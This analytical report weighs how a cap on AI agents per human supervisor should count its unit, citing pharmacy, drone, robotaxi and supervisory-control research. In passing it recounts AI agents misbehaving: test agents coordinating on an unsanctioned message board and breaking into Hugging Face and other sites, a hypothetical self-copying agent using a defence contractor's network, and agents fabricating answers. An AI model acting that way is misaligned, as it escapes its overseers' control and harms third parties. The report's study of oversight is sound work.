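# Choosing the counting unit for a cap on AI agents per human supervisor

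## What a cap on agents per supervisor is and what it has to specify

A cap on AI agents per supervisor is a legal or organisational limit on how much AI activity one person may be responsible for. It resembles the staffing ratios long used in healthcare. In its simplest form, it sets a maximum number of agents that anyone may supervise. But engineers can honestly describe the same piece of work as three agents or as thirty-nine, so anyone setting a cap has to choose the counting unit, meaning what the cap counts, before choosing the number. The main candidates are agents, tasks in progress, actions per hour, and workload weighted by risk. Some people would set no fixed number.

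### Agents, instances and supervisors

An agent is an AI model together with software that lets it work through a job in steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, describe those steps as a loop. The system plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, observes what happened, and repeats. The model does the planning. A program around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Further software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools, services and memory. A system without the loop is not an agent on this definition, which leaves out a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops. (The verbs are shorthand. By "plans", Reid and colleagues mean that the system produces output that people would associate with planning if a human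 had produced it.)

The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent has to wait for a person. Their placement matters for any count because it can determine whether the same agent needs its supervisor fifty times an hour or never.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own working memory. Two copies of one model, each handling a different invoice, are two instances. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and hands the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and directs. The supervisor is the person who is accountable for the agents' work and has the power to stop or correct it. Someone who reads a weekly summary but cannot intervene is not a supervisor in this sense, regardless of job title.

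A concurrent task is a job that has started but not finished and may need the supervisor. An action is one step in which an agent changes or queries something outside itself, such as making a payment or calling a database.

### An invented hour of invoice processing

In this invented example, one person in an accounts department supervises agents that process suppliers' invoices. During one hour, 3 orchestrators are running and each directs 12 subagents, which makes 3 + (3 × 12) = 39 instances. They have 60 tasks open between them, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order or waiting for a supplier to send a missing tax number. They take 2,400 actions, which are mostly look-ups but include 30 irreversible payments.

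| Counting unit | Count for the hour | Under a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrators | 3 | Within the limit |
| Instances | 39 | Within the limit |
| Concurrent tasks | 60 | Over the limit |
| Actions | 2,400 | Over the limit |

Every row describes the same supervisor with the same work in the same hour, but the cap permits or forbids it depending on the unit. A cap of ten "agents" would be worse than any of these, because the department could report 3 and an inspector 39 without either misreading the rule.

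The counts also differ in how well a person could keep up with them. At 2,400 actions an hour, an agent acts every second and a half, which is too fast for anyone to read. The 30 payments come to one every two minutes if they are evenly spaced, and a person might keep up with that, at least for a while. The payments are 1.25% of the actions and probably the part that the company's auditors would care about most, but the table has no separate row for them.

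### Why anyone wants a limit

Agents need supervisors because they fail in ways that are hard to foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. Agents have become far more capable since, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still found that agents fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their confidence.

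The case for a cap rests on the suspicion that a person who has a fair chance of catching one agent's mistakes is unlikely to catch them when watching dozens of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses this in terms of span of control, the number of subordinates one person can direct. It argues that even a single agent already acts too fast and too often for the human who is legally responsible for it, and that the mismatch becomes acute with many agents. Agents can also start other agents, in numbers that no one could review. Requiring a person to approve every step doesn't help much. Blycha and colleagues describe how reviewers facing a high volume come to rely on the machine's output, tire, and disengage, until they approve by reflex.

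Employers, however, have a standing financial incentive to add agents without adding supervisors. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight is expensive and undermines the main reason for using agents, which is that they work unattended. A numerical cap is a crude way to counter that incentive, but an inspector can check whether an employer complies.

These are legal and engineering arguments, though, not measurements of what a supervisor can handle. They support the worry that some limit exists, but they don't show where it is or whether a count of agents is the right way to express it.

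Instead of a cap, Blycha and colleagues favour a design in which the responsible person writes rules in advance, software checks each action against them before it happens, and only the cases that the rules cannot settle go to the person. One person could then answer for far more actions. If that worked, the number of referred cases would matter much more than the number of agents. But Blycha and colleagues are arguing for their own architecture, have not yet run the simulations meant to measure its effect, and concede that it does not cover how carefully a person considers each referred case.

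### The four parts of the rule

Existing limits on how many machines one person may control give an idea of what a cap has to specify. For small drones in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) bars anyone from flying, or acting as remote pilot in command or visual observer for, "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is preparing a broader rule for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, and that rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

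China has a looser limit for driverless taxis, set in trial guidelines rather than a statute. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a fully autonomous taxi to run with nobody from the operator on board if the city government approves, the taxi stays in a designated area, and the operator has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Less autonomous taxis must carry a safety officer, and so must buses unless they carry a driver. The permitted ratio therefore depends on what the machine can do and on what it carries.

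A workable cap would have to name its unit and define it closely enough that two inspectors reading the same system's logs would arrive at the same figure. Aircraft and taxis are easy to count because they are physically separate. A taxi cannot start another taxi, and an operator gains nothing by reporting three taxis as one. Software has no such physical boundary, which is why the invoice hour has four defensible totals.

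A cap has to specify who counts as a supervisor. The American drone rule applies to roles and covers the observer as well as the pilot, so adding an observer does not free the pilot to fly a second drone. The Chinese guidelines apply to a trained post, the remote safety officer, who must know the routes and traffic rules and be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency. Neither resolves the harder cases in an office. The invoice department might employ four supervisors but have only one on duty at night, and a ratio based on staff numbers would then make the night shift look four times better supervised than it is. The supervisor on duty might also spend half the hour on the phone to suppliers. A rule could count that person as a whole supervisor, as half of one, or as none during the call.

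Shared agents are even harder to count. If two people jointly supervise the 39 instances, the rule could count all 39 toward each person's cap, or divide them and count about 20 toward each. Dividing seems too lenient unless each instance is assigned to a named person, because otherwise each supervisor can assume the other is watching. Ten officers and thirty taxis satisfy the Chinese ratio, but the guidelines do not specify whether each officer watches three taxis of their own or all ten watch a common pool.

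**Over what period.** "At the same time" in the drone rule means at every moment. A cap on the average is less strict. Suppose the 36 subagents in the invoice hour ran only for the first thirty minutes. The peak would still be 39 instances, but the average over the hour would be 3 + 18 = 21. A cap of 30 would forbid this hour if it applied at every moment and permit it if it applied on average. The peak probably matters more for supervision, because a supervisor can't use a quiet half-hour at the end to catch a mistake that went through at the start.

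A cap on actions must always specify a period, because a count of actions at a single instant means nothing. The length of the period affects how closely actions can be bunched together. A limit of 30 irreversible payments an hour allows one every two minutes, but it also allows all 30 in the last minute. A shorter window would stop that burst, but it would also stop an ordinary payment run at the end of the month.

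A cap has to specify what happens when the limit is passed. The software could refuse to start another instance, hold new tasks in a queue, or call in a second supervisor. It could also let the work continue and record a breach for someone to punish later. The drone rule prohibits one person from flying several drones at once unless the operator first gets a waiver from the FAA, as the drone company Tempest Droneworx notes. The Chinese guidelines set no specific penalty for breaching the ratio. They require the operator to suspend service if serious hazards arise and it cannot guarantee safety, and they let local authorities order repairs or set stricter terms. Blycha and colleagues propose a more gradual response for agents, in which a flood of referred cases automatically narrows what the agents may do or brings in a second approver.

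Stopping everything when a system exceeds its cap can leave tasks half finished. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that undoing an agent's work requires a "safe state" to return to, and that for irreversible actions there may not be one. If the invoice system froze when it went over its cap, some suppliers would already have been paid, but the ledger might not yet include those payments. A limit that blocks new work and lets open tasks finish avoids this problem, but it leaves the supervisor over the limit for a while.

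### The law as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most prominent law on the subject. Its provision on human supervision, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended to July 2026, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, guard against over-relying on it, override its output and stop it safely. Article 14 sets no number of systems per person, so a company could try to comply with one supervisor for two systems or for two hundred, and any dispute would be over whether the oversight was effective.

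The only number in Article 14 is in paragraph 5, which sets a minimum number of people per decision rather than per system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The provision does not limit how many matches the same two people may check in a day.

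None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* both give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which includes Article 14 because it is in Section 2.

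Even then, the duty will be more limited than it looks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act obliges providers, the companies that supply a system, to design it for oversight and to specify oversight measures for its users. It does not clearly oblige deployers, the organisations that use the system, to carry out those measures. The deployer's one explicit oversight duty is to assign the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category. The stand-alone uses on the list include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so the invoice department would probably have no duties under Article 14.

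American law is more scattered and no more specific about numbers. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026) reports that no country has enacted a single comprehensive statute on AI agents, and that companies in the United States face a patchwork of state laws. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* documents that bills calling for a human in the loop use phrases such as "significant oversight" and "meaningful review", and that it is often unclear whether the human makes the decision or only hears the appeal. In a June 2026 inquiry into the ADMT Act, a law on automated decisions, officials were still seeking views on what makes human review meaningful, but Forkast found no mention in it of autonomous agents or multi-agent systems.

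A web search in December 2026 found no statute in any country that sets a maximum number of AI agents per supervisor. This was one targeted search, not a country-by-country check, so it could have missed a limit in a sector regulator's guidance.

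## The case for counting agents

Anyone drafting the first cap would probably start by counting agents, because people already understand that kind of rule. It can be stated in one sentence, such as "Nobody may supervise more than ten agents at once," and supervisors can easily tell whether they are complying.

A regulator can also cap the number of agents without estimating how much attention each one needs. To cap tasks or actions sensibly, it would have to know roughly how much attention each task or action takes, and the company running the agents will usually know more about that than the regulator. If the cap is ten agents per supervisor, a company with thirty per supervisor has broken the rule, however reliable it says its agents are. The American drone rule also sets a simple numerical limit.

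Software can also enforce a cap on agents before any work starts. If the cap is ten, it can refuse to start an eleventh agent, whereas nobody knows how many actions an agent will take until it has taken them.

The best argument that a headcount measures something real is that each agent instance has its own working memory. A supervisor who knows what one agent is doing knows little about what the next one is doing, so the number of agents is roughly the number of separate lines of work the supervisor has to follow. But ten agents that reformat dates use up as much of the cap as ten that pay suppliers, and a defender of the headcount has to accept that in exchange for a rule that is hard to dispute.

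### Davenport's "perhaps fewer than ten"

Davenport (2026), a management scholar who has co-written a book on agents, wants to outlaw large swarms of agents. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* argues that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that this is only possible with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more agents than that, Davenport writes, no human or group of humans could keep track of what they are doing.

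Taken literally, that limits the size of the swarm rather than the number of agents per supervisor. If a group of people can't follow fifty agents, hiring five more supervisors doesn't make the fifty legal. A cap per supervisor is more lenient, because a company can always run more agents by hiring more supervisors.

The post's evidence is mostly a list of incidents. In the best known, OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. Instead, they exchanged 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then broke into the model repository Hugging Face. Davenport also lists OpenAI agents that attacked the code-sharing site RubyGems, broke into a German programming site and got into Australian government websites, and hackers who use swarms to investigate targets and build malware. The largest swarm listed, of about 10,000 agents,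 solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. There, Davenport worries that the agents may have seen a human researcher's data, which has little to do with the number of agents.

These incidents are good reasons to worry about agents, and the message board is a good reason to worry about groups of them. But the post doesn't compare a small group with a large one under the same supervision. Where it gives a group's size, the number is in the hundreds or thousands, so the incidents would support a cap of 100 as strongly as a cap of ten. Davenport also quotes a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources and treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing them. That supports keeping swarms small enough to monitor, but not any particular limit. Davenport's "perhaps fewer than ten" is an experienced person's guess.

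Like Gardhouse and colleagues, Davenport accepts that human supervision undercuts the benefit of using agents, as MIT Sloan reported in an earlier article.

### Span of control and Graicunas's formula

Management theory has an old argument about a manager's span of control, not cited by Davenport, that supports a number in this range. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, published it in 1933, and *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it. Armies had long kept the number of subordinates per commander small. Graicunas quotes the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought the average brain could handle three to six other brains, and who described a politician at the head of Munitions nearly dying of overwork with seventeen "subchiefs".

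Graicunas wanted a theoretical reason for the practice, and found it in the relationships that a manager has to keep in mind. Managers usually count only one per subordinate. Graicunas counted three kinds. For n subordinates they are:

- **Direct single relationships**, between the manager and each subordinate alone. There are n.
- **Cross relationships**, between one subordinate and another. What Dick thinks of Harry differs from what Harry thinks of Dick, so each pair counts twice, which gives n(n − 1).
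- **Direct group relationships**, between the manager and a subordinate in the company of others. Each subordinate can appear with any combination of the other n − 1 people except the empty one, which gives n(2^(n−1) − 1).

These add up to n(2^(n−1) + n − 1). With four subordinates, the total is 4 × (8 + 3) = 44.

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
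| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |

Adding a fifth subordinate more than doubles the total number of relationships. Graicunas called this a 127% increase in complexity for a 20% increase in working capacity, though going from four people to five is actually a 25% increase. He recommended a maximum of five direct subordinates and "most probably, only four".

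Graicunas's arithmetic is right, but the recommended limit of about four subordinates doesn't follow from it. Graicunas assumes that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 direct group relationships. Those are exactly the figures for four subordinates, so the calculation assumes the limit it is meant to establish. The chapter supports the limit with experienced people's opinions and the finding that most people can repeat only about six digits after hearing them once, but it contains no measurements of managers.

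The formula also treats every possible relationship as a real one, and gives a passing conversation between two colleagues the same weight as the manager's dealings with the whole team. Graicunas admits that nobody can assign comparable weights to the different kinds, and takes the most inclusive count as the safest. The same chapter includes a less inclusive count, which counts each pair and each group once and gives 21, 41 and 283 relationships for four, five and eight subordinates. A manager who could handle 44 relationships could therefore have four subordinates on the most inclusive count and five on the less inclusive one, so the limit depends partly on the counting unit.

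The chapter makes an exception for routine work, and for subordinates whose work does not affect their colleagues'. The commander of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another, and Graicunas thought that manageable. Managers who prefer wide spans have also pointed to seemingly well-run organisations with more than five or six people under one boss, and to the savings on management. Nickols (2011) reviews these objections in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* and concludes that there is "no hard answer", because the right span depends on the manager, the work and how much the subordinates have to deal with one another.

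For AI agents, the exception probably matters more than the formula. In the invented hour of invoice processing, the formula gives 18 relationships for the 3 orchestrators and about 10.7 trillion for the 39 instances. The second figure is absurd as a measure of workload. If each subagent handles its own invoices and deals only with its orchestrator, nearly all of those relationships don't exist. But somebody has to make sure of that, and OpenAI's 1,200 agents were also supposed to be working separately.

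How the agents are connected also affects how well they work. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied ideas from research on human management to AI agents. On the ProgramLab test, choosing the better team structure for the same ten agents raised their results by up to 13 points. This is indirect evidence, because the study measured the agents' performance rather than the strain on a supervisor. Still, a cap of ten agents would treat both team structures the same.

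### How pharmacy law writes a headcount

Many American states limit how many pharmacy technicians each pharmacist may supervise, and their laws show how a headcount works when someone has to enforce it. Technicians count out pills and label bottles, and a pharmacist is responsible for their work. The definitions in these laws do much to determine how the limit applies, although the number gets most of the attention.

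California counts technicians by what they are doing. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025), a pharmacy with one pharmacist may have at most three technicians performing "packaging, manipulative, repetitive, or other nondiscretionary tasks". The bill raised that number from one but kept the long-standing description of the tasks. The state's list of these tasks includes taking drugs from stock, counting, pouring, mixing, labelling and packaging, according to *Pharmacy Technician Requirements Across the States* (2022), a chart by the National Association of Chain Drug Stores, a trade group. People doing clerical work don't count, and the ratio doesn't apply in some settings, such as prisons and state hospitals. For riskier jobs, such as giving vaccinations, the bill sets a separate, stricter limit of one technician in a pharmacy with one pharmacist.

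Minnesota's rule, which the Minnesota Legislature publishes as *Pharmacy Technicians*, exempts people who are "used solely for clerical duties", and typing doesn't count as clerical if it involves entering prescription data. Because of the word "solely", a technician who fills bottles all morning and does the billing for an hour after lunch stays in Minnesota's count all day, but seems to drop out of California's for that hour.

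Whether interns count is less clear. Arkansas adopted a limit of four support staff per pharmacist in 2025. NACDS reports that the limit covers technicians and "other non-intern personnel", but not clerks, delivery staff, graduate interns or interns on accredited programmes. ACHC's *Board of Pharmacy Rules*, a summary from a healthcare accreditation body, says the same limit covers interns and technicians "collectively". The two summaries agree only if interns outside the accredited programmes count, and a pharmacy manager who read only one could easily get the number wrong. In Alaska, by contrast, even a cashier or bookkeeper assigned to the dispensing area needed a technician's licence in 2022, according to the NACDS chart, although the state had no ratio for them to count towards.

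A headcount also has to define who counts as a supervisor. The Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Bill No. 906* (2025) limits retail pharmacies to four technicians "for every one licensed pharmacist", a ratio that took effect on 1 November 2025, according to the state pharmacy board's *Rule Impact Statement*. On that wording alone, a pharmacy might try to count a pharmacist who was off duty. The board's own version of the ratio, in its *Notice of Rulemaking Intent*, specifies a supervising pharmacist "on duty".

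Some states adjust the number for training. The Minnesota statute, *Pharmacy Technician* (2025), lets each pharmacist supervise three technicians, and lets the pharmacy as a whole add one more if at least one of its technicians has passed a recognised national exam. The Minnesota Legislature created that allowance in 2000. It is worth a lot to a pharmacy with one pharmacist, which goes from three technicians to four, and very little to one with five pharmacists, which goes from fifteen to sixteen. (A bill from April 2026, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966*, would abolish both the limit and the allowance.)

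Suppose one pharmacist is on duty in a shop with three technicians filling prescriptions, a fourth doing an hour of billing, a clerk at the till, a delivery driver, and an intern from an accredited programme. On a plain reading, California counts three people, so the shop is within its limit. Minnesota counts four, so the shop is over the limit unless one of the technicians is certified. Arkansas and Oklahoma also count four, which both allow. If the intern were not from an accredited programme, Arkansas would probably count five, and the shop would be over the limit even though everyone was doing the same work.

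The pharmacy rules work as headcounts only because each one comes with about a page of definitions. They are less help in choosing the number. In the NACDS chart, Alabama allowed three technicians per pharmacist, Colorado allowed six and Delaware had no ratio. Pharmacists in Colorado are unlikely to be able to watch twice as many people as pharmacists in Alabama, so the numbers probably came more from negotiation than from measurement.

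### One body, one shift, one registration

All of these definitions assume that the inspector can find the technicians. Minnesota makes that easy by requiring each technician to register with the pharmacy board, renew every year, wear a name badge on duty and post the registration where the board can see it. In the 2022 chart, Arizona had no ratio but limited the number of people by floor area, allowing three in a pharmacy of 300 square feet and one more for each extra 60 square feet. A floor-area limit works only because people take up space. A technician also works one shift at a time and can't be duplicated when the queue gets long.

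The main objection to counting agents is that an agent has no such boundary, as the invoice hour showed. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give an example set in 2030. A user accepts an AI app's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of small, cheap agents to test the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some part of this group has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there were, and whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. A cap of ten would allow them if they count as one agent but not if they count as eighteen. Agents can also merge, which lowers the count without reducing the work.

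The supervisor may not choose how many agents run. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) recalls expecting that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they build companies, then finding that AI systems had learned to organise the work themselves. A cap on the number of agents would therefore have to limit the software that starts them, since the supervisor might learn the total only afterwards.

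The best reply is that the law can create a boundary where no natural one exists, as it does for companies, which have no bodies either. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would have a secure digital certificate, and an action taken without the certificate would not legally count as the corporation's. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant limited permissions to other AIs. Every certified action would then be traceable to a human owner, however many copies were involved.

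Arbel and colleagues designed this to settle who is liable, and one of their corporations could contain any number of agents, so a cap on corporations per supervisor would do little to limit the number of agents. But a regulator could use the certificate to count agents. Every running instance would need its own certificate, naming a supervisor, before it could make a payment or open a database. Under a cap of ten, the system would not issue a supervisor an eleventh certificate while ten were active. Two inspectors reading the same register should then get the same total, whereas the two summaries of the Arkansas rule could lead them to different totals.

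Certificates would make agents about as easy to count as technicians, but capping their number would do less to limit the supervisor's workload. A technician can fill only so many bottles in a shift, so a limit on technicians also loosely limits the number of prescriptions the pharmacist has to check. A certificate doesn't limit how much work one agent takes on, and an employer with ten certificates has a strong incentive to give each agent as much work as possible.

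## The case for counting concurrent tasks

A cap on concurrent tasks counts the work that a headcount leaves out. If an employer with ten agents gives each of them thirty invoices, the headcount stays at ten but the number of open tasks rises to 300. The argument for this unit is that a supervisor's attention goes to jobs that are under way and may need a decision, not to idle agents. On this view, twelve open invoices need about as much attention whether they belong to one agent or to twelve, because the supervisor could face twelve questions either way.

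Foster (2026) similarly writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that people oversee conventional software by giving commands, but with agents the problem becomes where to direct their attention. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, also locates the bottleneck in what a person has to understand to steer and judge. Neither source measures this bottleneck, but robotics researchers have been measuring something close to it for more than twenty years.

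### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can keep working at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the basic quantities in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Then:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

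Suppose each robot works acceptably alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of its operator's time. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to 20/4 = 5 others, one after another, and return to the first just as its performance starts to slip, so one operator can handle 5 + 1 = 6 robots.

The same arithmetic works for mixed teams. Each of these robots takes up 4 minutes in every 24, or a sixth of the operator's time, and a team is feasible only if the shares add up to no more than one. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues developed this use of neglect time in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). Three such robots take up half the operator's time, and ten others that each need 2 minutes in every 40 take up the other half. These thirteen machines need as much attention as six of the first kind, which is a strong argument against a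 plain headcount.

The simple formula assumes that the operator moves between machines instantly. If each intervention also involves 2 minutes of waiting, perhaps because the operator has to work out what the robot was doing, the result is 20/(4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3, so the operator can handle four robots instead of six.

A blog post about AI agents, *the human is the new bottleneck*, describes two ways for developers to raise the ratio. They can let agents stay useful for longer without a person, or they can make each hand-back quicker to judge, for example with a summary that takes ten seconds to assess. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes would raise the fan-out from 6 to 11, and so would halving the interaction time to 2 minutes. Such improvements make a cap harder to set. The right number depends on the agent and on the supervisor's interface, so a limit of six tasks could be sensible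 one year and far too strict the next.

### Experiments with several aircraft

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell examined how much waiting matters. In their simulation, one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft with varying amounts of help from the software. At the most automated setting, which they call management by exception, the software acted unless the operator stopped it.

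An aircraft could wait because the operator needed time to get reoriented and respond, was busy with another aircraft, or had not noticed that this one needed attention. When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%. Failure to notice was the largest cause. Even under management by exception, which should have removed most of the queueing, the prediction was 36% lower than without the waits.

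So the simple formula overpredicted capacity, at worst by a factor of three. However, the 67% drop was calculated from timings with four aircraft rather than measured by adding aircraft until operators failed.

An earlier experiment did vary the number. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets while handling other duties. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. The results also suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. Applied to the robots above, that threshold would allow 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 robots.

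On this evidence, one person could reasonably supervise twelve missiles, but twelve of the robots would be far too many, because a missile on course needs very little supervision. The 70% figure seems more likely to apply to other work than any particular number of machines, as the argument from attention predicts.

Applying fan-out to AI agents requires care for two reasons. First, fan-out was designed to find out how many machines an operator can keep productive, whereas a cap is supposed to ensure that somebody catches mistakes. Second, measuring neglect time requires knowing when a machine has stopped working acceptably. A robot that has stopped moving is easy to spot, but an agent can keep producing plausible work long after it has gone wrong. An agent that never stops to ask a question would appear to have unlimited neglect time, so a company could raise its calculated fan-out by switching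 the questions off.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) puts the figure at 19 hours in the company's research organisations. Yet *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

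The first figure is a ratio of agent hours to working hours, so it doesn't show how many agents or tasks each person handles at once. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the calculation. It counts only sessions that employees started themselves, includes the hours of any subagents, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. An employee who spends an hour on one job with six subagents running throughout therefore contributes six agent hours, the same as an employee with six unrelated jobs open, whose hour is probably much more hectic.

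The waiting figure is more informative about concurrency. At 80%, a session that is open for an hour contains 12 minutes of work and 48 of waiting, so five open sessions contain about as much agent work as one that never stopped. Since the agents are mostly idle, their number isn't what limits the work, and opening another session would mostly add to the waiting. But the 80% combines time someone spent reading before replying, answering a different agent, and at lunch. Without a breakdown, nobody can use it to work out how many sessions are too many.

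An agent that has stopped for an answer does no damage while it waits, so waiting isn't a sign of poor supervision either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The worry for a cap is that people will hurry to clear the queue. Dominguez reports one reassuring result from the study on this point, that engineers removed or reverted agent-written code no more often than code they had written by hand in the same month and the same directory. This result covers only code, where automated tests can catch many mistakes before a person has to.

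One engineer interviewed for the study described a problem that the hours don't capture. The engineer compared the agents to small children, who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the supervisor has to open each one to find out whether it matters, so even a trivial task takes some attention. This strengthens the case for counting all open tasks alike.

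Some attention goes to "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents and building tools to monitor them, rather than to ordinary tasks. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent on meta-work rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. A cap on tasks would probably miss most of it.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

In a driverless taxi fleet, the number of cars can differ greatly from the number of requests for human help. When a car meets something its software can't resolve, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request to the company's remote assistants, who mostly answer questions or suggest a way around rather than drive the car themselves.

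Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars spent 2–4% of their time receiving assistance (Kolodny, 2023, *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*, CNBC). That gives an average of between 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 and 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 live requests per assistant. An assistant responsible for twenty cars would therefore usually be handling one request or none at a time.

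Waymo, the largest American operator, has a still higher ratio of cars to staff. In February 2026 it told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if parked cars don't count, while the Chinese guidelines allow three per safety officer. The cars probably need help at very different rates, since differences in duties and vehicles seem unlikely to let an American assistant attend to fourteen times as much as a Chinese safety officer.

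This supports counting tasks less than it first appears to, because a taxi ride is a concurrent task, and counting rides instead of cars would change very little. The number of live requests is very different from the number of cars, so the obvious lesson would be to count only live requests.

A power cut that put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco in December 2025 suggests why that would be a mistake. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation first. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. An average of less than one request per assistant does not show the risk of such a backlog. Fan-out has the same weakness, because it relies on the assumption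 that machines need help at different times.

The number of open tasks is a better guide to the supervisor's worst hour, because it limits how many requests can arrive at once. If a supplier database went down in the hypothetical invoice department, all 60 open tasks might need the supervisor within a few minutes, even if they had needed little attention until then. I think this is the strongest reason to count all open tasks, not just those that currently need the supervisor.

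### One process at a time in Texas pharmacies

Texas has tried combining a headcount with a limit on what each person does at once. Under the rule quoted in the Texas Federation of Drug Stores' *Petition for Rule Change* (2024), an ordinary community pharmacy may have five technicians per pharmacist if it stocks no more than 20 different prescription drugs, makes no sterile preparations, and ensures that at least four of the five are fully qualified. Its written policies must also restrict those technicians to "one process at a time". A technician preparing prescriptions, for example, may not phone doctors for refill authorisations at the same time.

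With that condition, a limit of five technicians also limits the work to five processes. A rule for agents could similarly allow ten agents with one open task each. The employer from the start of this section could then no longer give each agent thirty invoices at once.

But a process in the Texas rule is a kind of work, so a technician who fills bottles all day is involved in one process, whether that means fifty bottles or three hundred. The condition stops technicians from switching between kinds of work, which may well prevent mistakes, but it doesn't limit how much the pharmacist has to check. The rule text in the petition also has a general ratio of six technicians per pharmacist, with at most three trainees among them and no one-process condition, so few pharmacies would seem to need the ratio of five that carries the condition.

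The petition is a request for the state to lift the ratio for central-fill pharmacies, which prepare prescriptions for other branches and are closed to the public. Technicians there only fill prescriptions, restock the machines and manage the inventory. They ask pharmacists fewer questions, and the Texas Federation of Drug Stores argues that this leaves more capacity for supervision. This is essentially the fan-out argument that a pharmacist can supervise more technicians if each one interrupts less often. It is plausible, but the federation's members would save money on pharmacists, and the petition includes no error rates to support it.

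### Bundling and splitting tasks

The most serious objection to this unit is that tasks have no set boundaries. The invoice department could accurately report its 60 open tasks as a single task, "process this morning's invoices".

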